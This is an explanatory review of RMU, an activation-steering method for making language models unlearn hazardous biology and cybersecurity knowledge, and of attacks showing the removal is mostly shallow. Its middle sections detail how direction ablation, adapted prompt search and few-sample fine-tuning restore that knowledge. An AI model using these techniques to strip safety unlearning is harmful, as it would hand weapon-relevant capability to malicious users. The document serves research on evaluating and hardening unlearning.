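# Proposed fixes that make activation-steering unlearning (RMU) harder to reverse

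## What does RMU change in a model, and why can it be undone?

Machine unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained AI model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Interest in it began with privacy, because people who withdraw their data from a company may also want it removed from the models trained on it. Researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, including to knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers already train models to refuse questions about these topics, but a model that refuses still contains the knowledge, and a prompt designed to get around the refusal (a jailbreak) can sometimes extract it. Removing the knowledge would prevent this.

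*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the best-known methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge. It remains a standard baseline, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still builds on it. RMU fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) until hazardous text pushes the model's internal activations toward a large random vector, which the later layers turn into gibberish. It does not locate the hazardous knowledge and delete it. RMU works well on its inventors' own tests, but anyone who holds the model's weights can undo much of the effect, which has prompted a series of proposed repairs.

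### Why reversal matters for open weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the outputs can filter prompts, watch for abuse and replace the model at any time. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, inspect the model's activations, edit the weights and train the model further, and no one can recall the downloaded copies.

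Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, whose weights stay private. They assume that an adversary can write hostile prompts or fine-tune the model through the company's interface, and that the company applies unlearning afterwards, just before it puts the model into service. Much of the protection comes from this order. If the developer publishes the weights, the adversary can fine-tune the model after unlearning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and state that unlearning on their benchmark does not address relearning in open models.

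The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a review by an international group of experts, describes an ideal for judging whether unlearning is good enough for open weights. An unlearned model should remain unable to show the unwanted behaviour when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. The review added that existing methods often fall short.

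In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) recovered most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on only ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. Fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning by accident. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues took image classifiers that had unlearned particular pictures and trained them further on only the other pictures. Accuracy on the unlearned pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. This result may not carry over to language models, but people download open models largely to fine-tune them, so accidental reversal is also of some concern.

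### The texts and the tests

RMU needs two sets of text, a forget set that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents the knowledge to keep. Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from research papers and the cybersecurity forget set from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also collected a retain set of harmless biology and computing text, but instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU worked better with Wikitext because training on text too similar to the forget set tended to restore the removed knowledge.

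To measure the result, Li and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and domain experts removed whatever they judged sensitive. The score is therefore an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge. To check how well it works, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. One of their test models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU.

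MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both MMLU and WMDP, so an ideal unlearned model would score about 25% on the relevant parts of WMDP and keep its old score on MMLU.

### The RMU loss

A typical language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so whatever an early layer writes remains available to all later layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a bank of artificial neurons. A neuron has an input direction, which determines when it fires, and an output direction, which is the vector it adds to the stream when it fires.

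RMU picks one layer, the target layer, and trains on the residual stream as it leaves that layer. Write $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ for the stream at token $t$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the same quantity in an untouched copy of the original. The forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

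Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length one. Li and colleagues draw its entries uniformly between 0 and 1 once before training, then keep the vector fixed. The steering coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The term is the squared distance between the activation and that target, averaged over the tokens of a text $x$ and then over the forget set. It reaches zero only if every token of every hazardous text produces the same vector, and the stream would then contain no information to distinguish one hazardous sentence from another.

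The retain term has the same shape, with the original model's own activations as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

RMU minimises $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where the retain weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises changes in how the model processes ordinary text. Li and colleagues update only the MLPs in the target layer and the two layers before it.

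RMU steers activations toward a random vector. An earlier version steered them toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's, but Li and colleagues found that the benefit came from making the activations longer, whichever way they pointed. They therefore switched to a random direction and kept the increase in length. This simplified the method, but it also suggests why RMU can be undone, since making activations larger may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

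### A worked example

For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers, Li and colleagues set the target layer to 7, so training changes the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7. They set $c$ to 6.5 and the retain weight $\alpha$ to 1200. If the original activations were small enough to ignore, the forget term would start at 6.5² ≈ 42, and a drift of only 0.19 on ordinary text would add about as much to the loss (1200 × 0.19² ≈ 43). Training must therefore change the activations on hazardous text while leaving them almost unchanged on other text.

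Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, re-ran RMU with these settings for 500 training steps. Accuracy on WMDP-Biology fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, while accuracy on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP-Biology, so RMU removed about nine tenths of the measured biology knowledge. Li and colleagues' own run removed slightly less, leaving accuracy at 31.2% on biology and 57.1% on MMLU. The three older methods they compared with RMU did much worse. The one that removed the most biology knowledge still scored 43.8% on biology and lost seven points on MMLU.

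The MMLU average slightly understates RMU's side effects. In Li and colleagues' run, accuracy on college biology fell only five points, but accuracy on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. RMU removed introductory knowledge related to the hazardous material along with the material itself.

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the model might retain but not show in its answers. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activations) at every layer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They then used an automated search to try to jailbreak a larger model, Yi-34B, on two prompts. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps. After RMU, the model still produced gibberish at step 2,500, after more than seven hours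 of searching.

This is weaker evidence of removal than it appears. The search uses gradients to estimate which change of wording would bring the model closer to the forbidden answer. Dang and colleagues point out that if the activation at the target layer stays near $c\,\mathbf{u}$ whatever the prompt, a change of wording has almost no effect downstream and the gradient is close to zero. The search would then fail whether or not the knowledge was still in the weights. Something similar may well hold for the probes, which had to read answers out of activations that RMU had pushed toward a single point.

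### The junk direction

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, reported a few days' work on the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released. They ran hazardous prompts through both this model and the original, and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations diverge abruptly at the start of layer 8, where those of the RMU model also jump in length. This is exactly where the loss acts, because the input of layer 8 is the output of layer 7. They interpret this as the RMU model adding one large vector to the residual stream in a hazardous context, and otherwise doing almost nothing. They call the vector "junk", and the line it lies along is the junk direction.

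One way to test this is to stop the model from writing along the junk direction and measure how much accuracy it regains. The test requires the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, but no training. Arditi and Chughtai found two junk directions, one for each subject that RMU had removed, and blocked both together. The model stopped producing gibberish, and its activations moved back toward those of the original model. It regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Biology and about 45% of what it had lost on WMDP-Cyber. This share of the lost accuracy is called the recovery fraction. Applied to the scores that Li and colleagues published, these fractions would raise accuracy from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

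This crude measure works partly because the test removes only two of the 4,096 dimensions in Zephyr's residual stream. RMU never altered layers 8 to 31, so once the junk is gone, they process the stream exactly as they did before. The stream must also still have contained the original signal. If training had driven the forget term all the way to zero, removing the junk would have left an empty vector and no knowledge would have returned. Evidently training stopped well short of that, adding a disturbance large enough to lower the test scores while leaving the original signal in place.

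### What is left after the junk has gone

Arditi and Chughtai concluded that a large share of RMU's effect is shallow, meaning that junk covers knowledge the model still has. They called the rest deep, because some of the knowledge stayed out of reach even with the junk blocked. In their examples, blocking the junk could restore coherence without restoring the knowledge. When asked for a mutation that protects a virus against a certain drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model printed line breaks. With the junk blocked, the RMU model answered in fluent English that no such mutation was known.

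Arditi and Chughtai also offered a guess about the deep part. RMU's code changes only the output directions of the MLP neurons, not their input directions. A neuron that used to fire on hazardous text will therefore still fire on it, but training has turned its output toward the junk. Presumably the neuron's output once contributed something useful there, and blocking the junk would not restore that contribution. The guess fits the method well. The severe retain weight makes it more plausible still, because it penalizes changes to the model's behavior on other text and so favors changing neurons that fire on little besides hazardous text. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary checks of the guess were inconclusive.

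One test's failure to recover some knowledge is, I think, weak evidence that RMU removed it deeply, because a better test may recover more. Arditi and Chughtai could not restore 29% of the biology accuracy lost to RMU, but Łucki and colleagues soon raised an RMU model's biology score to 64.7% by removing directions from its activations. The score before unlearning was 64.4%, so most of that 29% was not knowledge that RMU had destroyed. Relearning attacks, which fine-tune an unlearned model to bring the knowledge back, also provide evidence against deep removal. Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and regained 88% of the original accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from the first.

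Nguyen Le, blogging as duahaulaplanh (2026), loosely replicated this result in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, applying RMU to Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model from Google, for an undergraduate thesis. Blocking a single junk direction, averaged over the two subjects, restored 74.2% of the lost accuracy on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity. (Figures calculated from the post's accuracy table are slightly higher, at 75.4% and 66.1%.) Blocking a random direction, a control that the 2024 note lacked, restored nothing, so the recovery comes from blocking the junk direction and not from tampering with activations in general.

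The biology result is an informal confirmation on a second model, but the cybersecurity result is much weaker. Gemma-2-2B scored only 34.9% on cybersecurity before RMU, which lowered the score by eight points, so recovering two thirds of the loss means regaining about five points. RMU also did more general harm to this model than to Zephyr, lowering MMLU from 49.7% to 43.4%, and blocking the junk direction reversed much of that loss too. Some of the apparent recovery of hazardous knowledge may therefore be a recovery of general ability.

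The way RMU draws $\mathbf{u}$ nearly guarantees that the junk directions for biology and cybersecurity will be similar. All the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ are positive, and two long vectors with entries drawn independently between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 before any training (1 would mean the same direction). If both subjects shared one $\mathbf{u}$, the similarity would start at 1. The post found a similarity above 0.8 at many layers, but this is weak evidence for duahaulaplanh's interpretation that the model had learned a single mechanism for both subjects.

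### The reply from RMU's authors

An RMU co-author replied to the 2024 note that the RMU paper had focused on customers who fine-tune a model through a company's interface, and that it was useful to see the method tested against a broader set of adversaries. The co-author had also begun to doubt whether "unlearning" was the right word, and wondered whether RMU might be closer to a robust kind of refusal. Łucki and colleagues give some support to that doubt. In their description, an RMU model is highly sensitive to keywords and behaves like a switch. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the distortion covers every token after it. This is fairly similar to refusal, except that detecting the concept disrupts the model's output instead of making it decline.

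The same team later pointed out that the paper had admitted the weakness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the weights. Li and colleagues wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set and found that RMU could not stop the performance from coming back. Both sides of the dispute accepted that somebody with the weights can reverse RMU, but they disagreed about whether this counts against a method built for closed models. It is clearly a problem for anyone who plans to publish the weights.

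### Where a repair could start

RMU disrupts a model's activations at one layer, using a single fixed vector of preset length. The training includes no adversary and leaves nearly all the original weights unchanged. Each of these features suggests a different fix.

The most modest proposals keep RMU's method and adjust its settings. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU scales the target to the length of the original activation, so that unlearning also works in later layers, where activations are already longer than a fixed $c$. Other proposals change what the steering aims at. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant that adds a random vector to the model's original activation, whereas RMU replaces the activation entirely. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features alike and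 proposes singling out those that carry the hazardous knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) moves the disruption to the MLP outputs, before they are added to the residual stream.

A second approach trains the model against attacks. In latent adversarial training, an optimiser perturbs the model's activations to elicit the unwanted knowledge, while the model is trained not to output it. Other methods simulate relearning attacks during training to make the knowledge harder to recover by fine-tuning the finished model.

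The most drastic proposals replace the old weights. Distillation trains a new network to match the output probabilities of the unlearned one, in the hope that knowledge that never shows in the outputs will not transfer. Training a network from scratch takes a lot of compute. A variant called Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) uses less by starting the new network from a copy of the unlearned model that the developer has partly damaged with noise.

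## How can deeper removal be told from better hiding?

RMU passed its inventors' tests, and the proposed fixes have passed theirs. A pass can mean that training destroyed the knowledge or only that it blocked the ways of retrieving it that were tested, and the scores may look the same in both cases. The most convincing evidence comes from fine-tuning the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, testing it on others that can't be inferred from them, and comparing its score with that of a model that never learned any of the facts but received the same fine-tuning. Few studies do this, so readers have to judge most results by what their tests could have detected.

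### Hiding and removal

Hiding means that the knowledge remains in the weights and a small change exposes it. Removal means that recovering the knowledge takes a tester about as much training data, computing time and effort as teaching it to a data-filtered model, which is trained from scratch without the forget data. A data-filtered model can still work out some answers from general knowledge, so removal does not require a score of exactly 25%, the chance level on a four-option test.

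Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the model's weights after its original training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but imagine a second world in which it is 1949, and in which a developer trains and unlearns the same model. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess, and no one can compute the quantity for a real language model. Attacks give a one-sided estimate of it. If an attack that could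 not have taught the answer recovers it, the weights must have held it, while a failed attack leaves the matter open.

Measuring how much effort it takes to recover knowledge allows for degrees of removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where the knowledge is weaker inside the model but still partly recoverable. A fix that raised the number of training examples needed for recovery from ten to many thousands would fall between the two, and could well be worth having. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach, and they ask developers to state whether they are aiming for that or for removal.

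Privacy researchers have long compared unlearned models with models retrained without the data to be forgotten. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) traces this comparison through image classifiers to two language-model benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. MUSE penalises forgetting too much as well as too little. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues object to comparing outputs alone, because a model could answer just as one trained on filtered data would and still store knowledge that an adversary could retrieve.

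### What the tester may change

Tests differ most in what they allow the tester to change: the prompt, the activations or the weights.

Prompt tests are the closest to ordinary use. If a new wording brings the answers back, customers who can only use the model through a company's interface can probably get them too. Failing to find such a wording is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights, because nobody can try every prompt. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that a model can suppress answers to particular forms of a question while keeping the underlying knowledge, so existing tests may substantially overestimate forgetting.

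A tester with access to the activations can search them for traces of the answer or edit them while the model runs. If deleting something from the activations recovers the answer, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, because a deletion adds little information from outside the model. Failing to find the answer in the activations is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the weights can store knowledge that doesn't appear in the activations for a given prompt.

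Testers with access to the weights can run the most powerful tests, chiefly fine-tuning. A model that resists a long and varied fine-tuning attack has passed the hardest test in common use. A failure is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can teach the model the knowledge again as well as expose knowledge that was only hidden. The interpretation depends on what the training data contained and how much of it the tester used.

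Damage to a model can also look like removal on any of these tests. A model that can no longer follow a biology question will resist every attack, but it will also be useless for biology work. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore evaluates models on the text to be forgotten, text on closely related subjects, and general text. RMU's loss of introductory virology would show up in the results on related subjects.

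### The recovery fraction

As a formula, the recovery fraction is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 65% before unlearning, 25% after it and 45% after an attack. Unlearning lowered its score by 40 points and the attack restored 20, so $R$ is 50%. If a weaker model starts at 50%, also falls to 25% and also returns to 45%, the attack has restored the same 20 points and both models end with the same score. But the weaker model's $R$ is 80%, because it lost only 25 points. $R$ is also higher if unlearning lowers the score less and the attack restores the same number of points. If the stronger model had fallen only to 35% and returned to 55%, its $R$ would be 67%. $R$ therefore means little without the scores used to calculate it, and when unlearning has removed only a few points, chance variation can change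 it greatly.

Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" instead divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, without subtracting the unlearned score. If these accuracies were 57% and 65%, the recovery rate would be 88%. The recovery fraction would be 80% if the unlearned score were 25% and the original score 65%. A model that only guessed, scoring 25%, would still have a recovery rate of 38%, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

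### What attacks recovered from RMU models

Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed, for safety purposes, if even one method recovers significant accuracy either without updating the weights or by updating them with data that contains almost nothing about the target. They had full access to the weights of the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B and of a version they had unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. They took the most probable of the letters A to D as each model's answer, so that a refusal or gibberish could not hide a correct choice.

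The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Biology. RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, and NPO lowered it to 29.5%. The recovery fractions below are calculated from the scores that Łucki and colleagues published.

| Test | What the tester uses or changes | RMU score (recovery fraction) | NPO score (recovery fraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | Activations, read only | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) |
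| Adapted prompt search | Prompt, found with the help of the weights | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) |
| Removing directions | Activations, edited | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) |
| Deleting selected weights | Weights, no training | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | Weights | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | Weights | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) |

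RMU looks better than NPO when judged by its activations, but worse on every other test. A developer who relied on readings from intermediate layers would have chosen the model that is easier to restore. However, NPO lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of NPO's resistance may come from wider damage to the model.

Łucki and colleagues also trained a third copy of the model to refuse the hazardous questions. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples restored 80% of that model's lost accuracy, compared with 92% for RMU. On this test, RMU was easier to undo than the refusal training it was meant to improve on.

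### Relearning from data too thin to teach the answers

Ten samples from a retain set can hardly contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so if fine-tuning on those samples brings the answers back, the model presumably already held them. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* for a test they called benign relearning. They fine-tuned unlearned models on public or general material that was related to the forgotten subject but did not answer the test questions.

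For WMDP, they fine-tuned on paragraphs of general knowledge that a language model had written from public articles. They asked the model 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded each written answer from 1 to 10. The average for a model unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign low probability to the forget text, rose from 1.27 to 6.2. The content of the relearning text mattered, so fine-tuning alone evidently does not restore the knowledge. In a separate multiple-choice test, a gradient-ascent model scored 24.7% before relearning, 25.1% after training on gibberish, 43.8% after relevant text in German and 47.8% after relevant text in English.

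To check whether models could learn the target facts from the relearning text itself, Hu and colleagues took models that had never learned those facts and trained them on the same kind of text. These models gained nothing. The check covered fictional authors, lists of names and passages from *Harry Potter*, but not WMDP, because the models' original training had included that subject and no model without that training was available. The hazardous-knowledge results therefore depend on Hu and colleagues having kept the answers out of the relearning text.

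Depending on the attack and the measure, RMU appeared to have removed almost all of the model's knowledge or hardly any of it. Unlearning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and relearning raised it to 48.1%, a recovery fraction of 83%. Relearning raised the grade for written answers only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original model, and most outputs still repeated a single token. When the attack also used knowledge of which layer RMU had altered, the grade rose to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%.

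Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to association. They trained a model to memorise lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it only on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" in 100% of trials after 17 relearning steps when the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, but never when it had occurred only once. Benign relearning may therefore fail to recover facts that have few links to anything else, even if they are still in the weights.

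*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes how much a shared topic matters and finds that shared sentence structure matters more. A defence might therefore pass a relearning test only because the tester's text had the wrong sentence structure.

### Prompt attacks and uninformative gradients

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods across three model families on WMDP-Biology, using attacks that need no access to the weights. They rewrote the questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms or put irrelevant text in front. They scored both the answer letter each model wrote and the one it gave the highest probability. They also trained probes on the activations.

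One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but one kind of filler text raised it to 57.3%, and the probes began to detect the answers at the same time. RMU's accuracy hardly changed under any rewording, and the probes did not detect the answers. Four other methods, including RMU combined with latent adversarial training, were also robust, but these models did worse on general knowledge too, and Jang and colleagues suspect that part of their robustness is a general loss of ability.

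Jang and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that RMU withstands simple rewording, but not their broader description of its removal as robust. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% accuracy on an RMU model by changing only the prompt, although they needed the model's weights to find that prompt. Jang and colleagues' own figures also contain a hint of surviving knowledge. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were a single valid letter, but about 40% of those were correct, well above chance. The study counted every other answer as a random guess with a 25% chance of being correct, which lowered the overall score to about 30%.

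RMU had earlier defeated the gradient-guided prompt search that Li and colleagues tried. The explanation from Dang and colleagues, that RMU leaves such a search almost no gradient, applies to other defences too. Let $x$ stand for the vectors that represent the prompt, $h$ for the activation at the target layer and $L$ for the loss that the search tries to lower. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

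If a defence gives $h$ nearly the same value for every hazardous prompt, $\partial h/\partial x$ is close to zero, and so is the whole product.

A gradient shows only the effect of small changes to the current prompt. A very different prompt might leave the defence inactive and draw out the full answer, but a search can't follow the gradient to it if the gradient is near zero. A failed search therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden. Łucki and colleagues could tell the difference because they changed the search's goal to keeping the model from recognising the subject. That search restored 70% of the lost biology accuracy without changing the weights.

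Fine-tuning has a similar problem, since a defence can make the usual training settings ineffective. Deeb and Roger tested one method designed to resist fine-tuning. By searching a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A report that a defence survived is therefore stronger evidence when the attacker tried more settings.

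### Does recovery prove that the knowledge was there?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the main objection to all this evidence. They argue that some attacks put new information into the model, so a recovered answer may have come from the attack itself.

Feng and colleagues argue that a prompt could, in principle, contain the answer key. The adapted prompt search of Łucki and colleagues produces 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Each token can carry about 15 bits, so the prompt could hold roughly 1,500. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so specifying the right one for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. Feng and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Biology questions until it had memorised them, and used it and seven of the questions to find a prompt. Adding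 this prompt before the questions raised the accuracy of the original small model, which had not been through unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The bit count shows only how much information a prompt could hold. Łucki and colleagues built their prompt with six WMDP questions, which offer no obvious way to find the answers to more than a thousand others. The experiment with the small model is more troubling, because accuracy rose by 14 points although there was no unlearning to reverse. Answers may have leaked into the prompt through the model that had memorised them, or the prompt may have helped a weak model handle multiple-choice questions. In either case, a tester should try the same prompt on a model that lacks the knowledge before attributing the gain to knowledge left in the unlearned model.

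Fine-tuning can mislead in a similar way. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of them. Microsoft had released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model could not have known the answers. Its accuracy nevertheless rose significantly on questions about other authors that it had never seen. The invented biographies must share patterns that help with guessing, and a tester who found the same gain in an unlearned model would have wrongly blamed the unlearning. (Feng and colleagues also attribute the 62.4% in the table above to five retain-set samples. The samples came from the forget set, but the result for ten retain-set samples, 61.6%, is nearly as high.)

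Measured recovery also depends on the form of the answer. With the adapted prompt, the RMU model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter, and 26.3% when they judged the text it wrote. They conclude that such attacks may overstate what a model knows. Hu and colleagues' RMU results show the same pattern, although their second attack brought back much of the written quality. The more likely explanation is that choosing a letter needs less of the model to work than writing a paragraph does, so a weak attack restores only the easier task. A report of recovery should give both measures, because an adversary's real questions don't come with answer options.

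Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information an attack can bring in, and test several answer formats. Feng and colleagues do not show that RMU removed the knowledge.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's design answers much of the objection. They unlearn a set of independent facts and split it at random into T, which the attacker receives, and V, which the attacker does not. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the model is then tested on V. Knowing when Juan Carlos became King of Spain doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man, so learning T should not teach the model V. If accuracy on V recovers anyway, the fine-tuning has presumably undone something that was blocking both sets of facts.

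Deeb and Roger built three sets of facts that models learn in their original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and a reduced WMDP. They cut WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing those that drew on the same facts or tested a skill. In each run, the attacker trained on 628 facts and was tested on 157 others. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one format.

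Retraining experiments suggest that RMU mostly hides knowledge rather than removing it. For Llama 3 8B, when unlearning reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% on all three sets and for all three methods tested, including RMU. To test whether RMU had been too weak because it had to protect the rest of the model, Deeb and Roger strengthened it until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered the forgotten facts in the set of years. It also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released.

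Deeb and Roger tested the method on a model that was certain to still contain the unlearned information. They taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

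The design doesn't rule out that retraining on T might improve a model's guessing on V, as it did for Feng and colleagues' invented authors. Deeb and Roger measured this effect for the random birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2%, six points above chance. They had no such model for the years or the WMDP questions. A six-point gain would be far too small to explain their results there, but testing a model trained on data that excluded those facts would settle the question.

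Passing this test does not prove removal either. Retraining on some facts can recover others because the same mechanism tends to hide many facts. A method that hid each fact separately, in a different part of the network, might pass without removing any of them. The test also needs facts that do not imply one another, so it cannot be used to check whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

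Data-filtered models take little compute to make only when a tester invents the facts and adds them by fine-tuning, and unlearning affects such facts differently from those learned in the original training. On the random birthdays, the recovery rate for two of Deeb and Roger's methods fell below 35%, although it stayed high for RMU. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise finds that knowledge from the original training fades more slowly under unlearning than knowledge from fine-tuning. Tests on invented facts will therefore tend to make a defence look more effective than it is.

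In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) accepted that drawback to get the missing comparison. He taught two small models the birth cities of invented people and trained others without the people to be forgotten. He also built models that hid the cities by construction, using frozen lower layers much as Deeb and Roger had. He could then check which tests distinguish a model that hides facts from one that never learned them. He scored each test by the probability that a forgotten fact ranks higher in one model than in the other; a score of 0.5 means the test cannot tell them apart. Asking the models questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Probes gave 0.81 or more at the last layer. Training on half of the forgotten people and testing on the other half gave 0.65 to 0.80.

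Kaleem then applied these tests to an RMU version of Qwen3-0.6B. Probes scored 0.50 at the last layer, the score expected if the model had never known the cities. The relearning test scored 0.82, higher than for any of the models built to hide them. Probes can therefore detect one kind of hiding and miss the kind that RMU produces. The study is a single-author preprint on very small models, and RMU met the study's criteria for successful unlearning on only one of them. However, the result fits what Łucki and colleagues found on a model more than ten times the size.

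Kaleem also noticed that unlearned models gave the correct city a far lower probability than a model that had never learned the answer. For RMU, the log-probability was about 8 nats lower on average, which makes the correct city roughly 3,000 times less likely. Not knowing the answer wouldn't make the correct city less likely than the false ones. If a model ranks it below them, the model's weights still depend on which city is correct, so the information is still there by Deeb and Roger's definition. This inference is safer for NPO, which lowers the probability of specific answers, than for RMU, which disrupts all of the output and may make every city unlikely.

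## Does changing the layer or the steering coefficient help?

The easiest way to repair RMU is to keep its loss but change the layer it acts on and the length of the vector it steers toward. Better settings lower the test scores further, and at more layers, but they do not seem to remove more knowledge. Adaptive RMU, the best-known variant, regains about as much of its lost biology accuracy as plain RMU when a tester stops the model from writing along the junk directions. Dang and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* still used it as a baseline in 2026.

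### Why RMU fails in later layers

Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with each target layer from 3 to 31, keeping the steering coefficient $c$ at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and was largely ineffective at layers 11 to 31. They trace the difference to the length of the activations. In the early layers, activations on forget text start out shorter than 6.5, and training lengthens them until they approach the target. In the later layers, they start out longer than 6.5, training leaves their length unchanged, and the forget loss does not converge.

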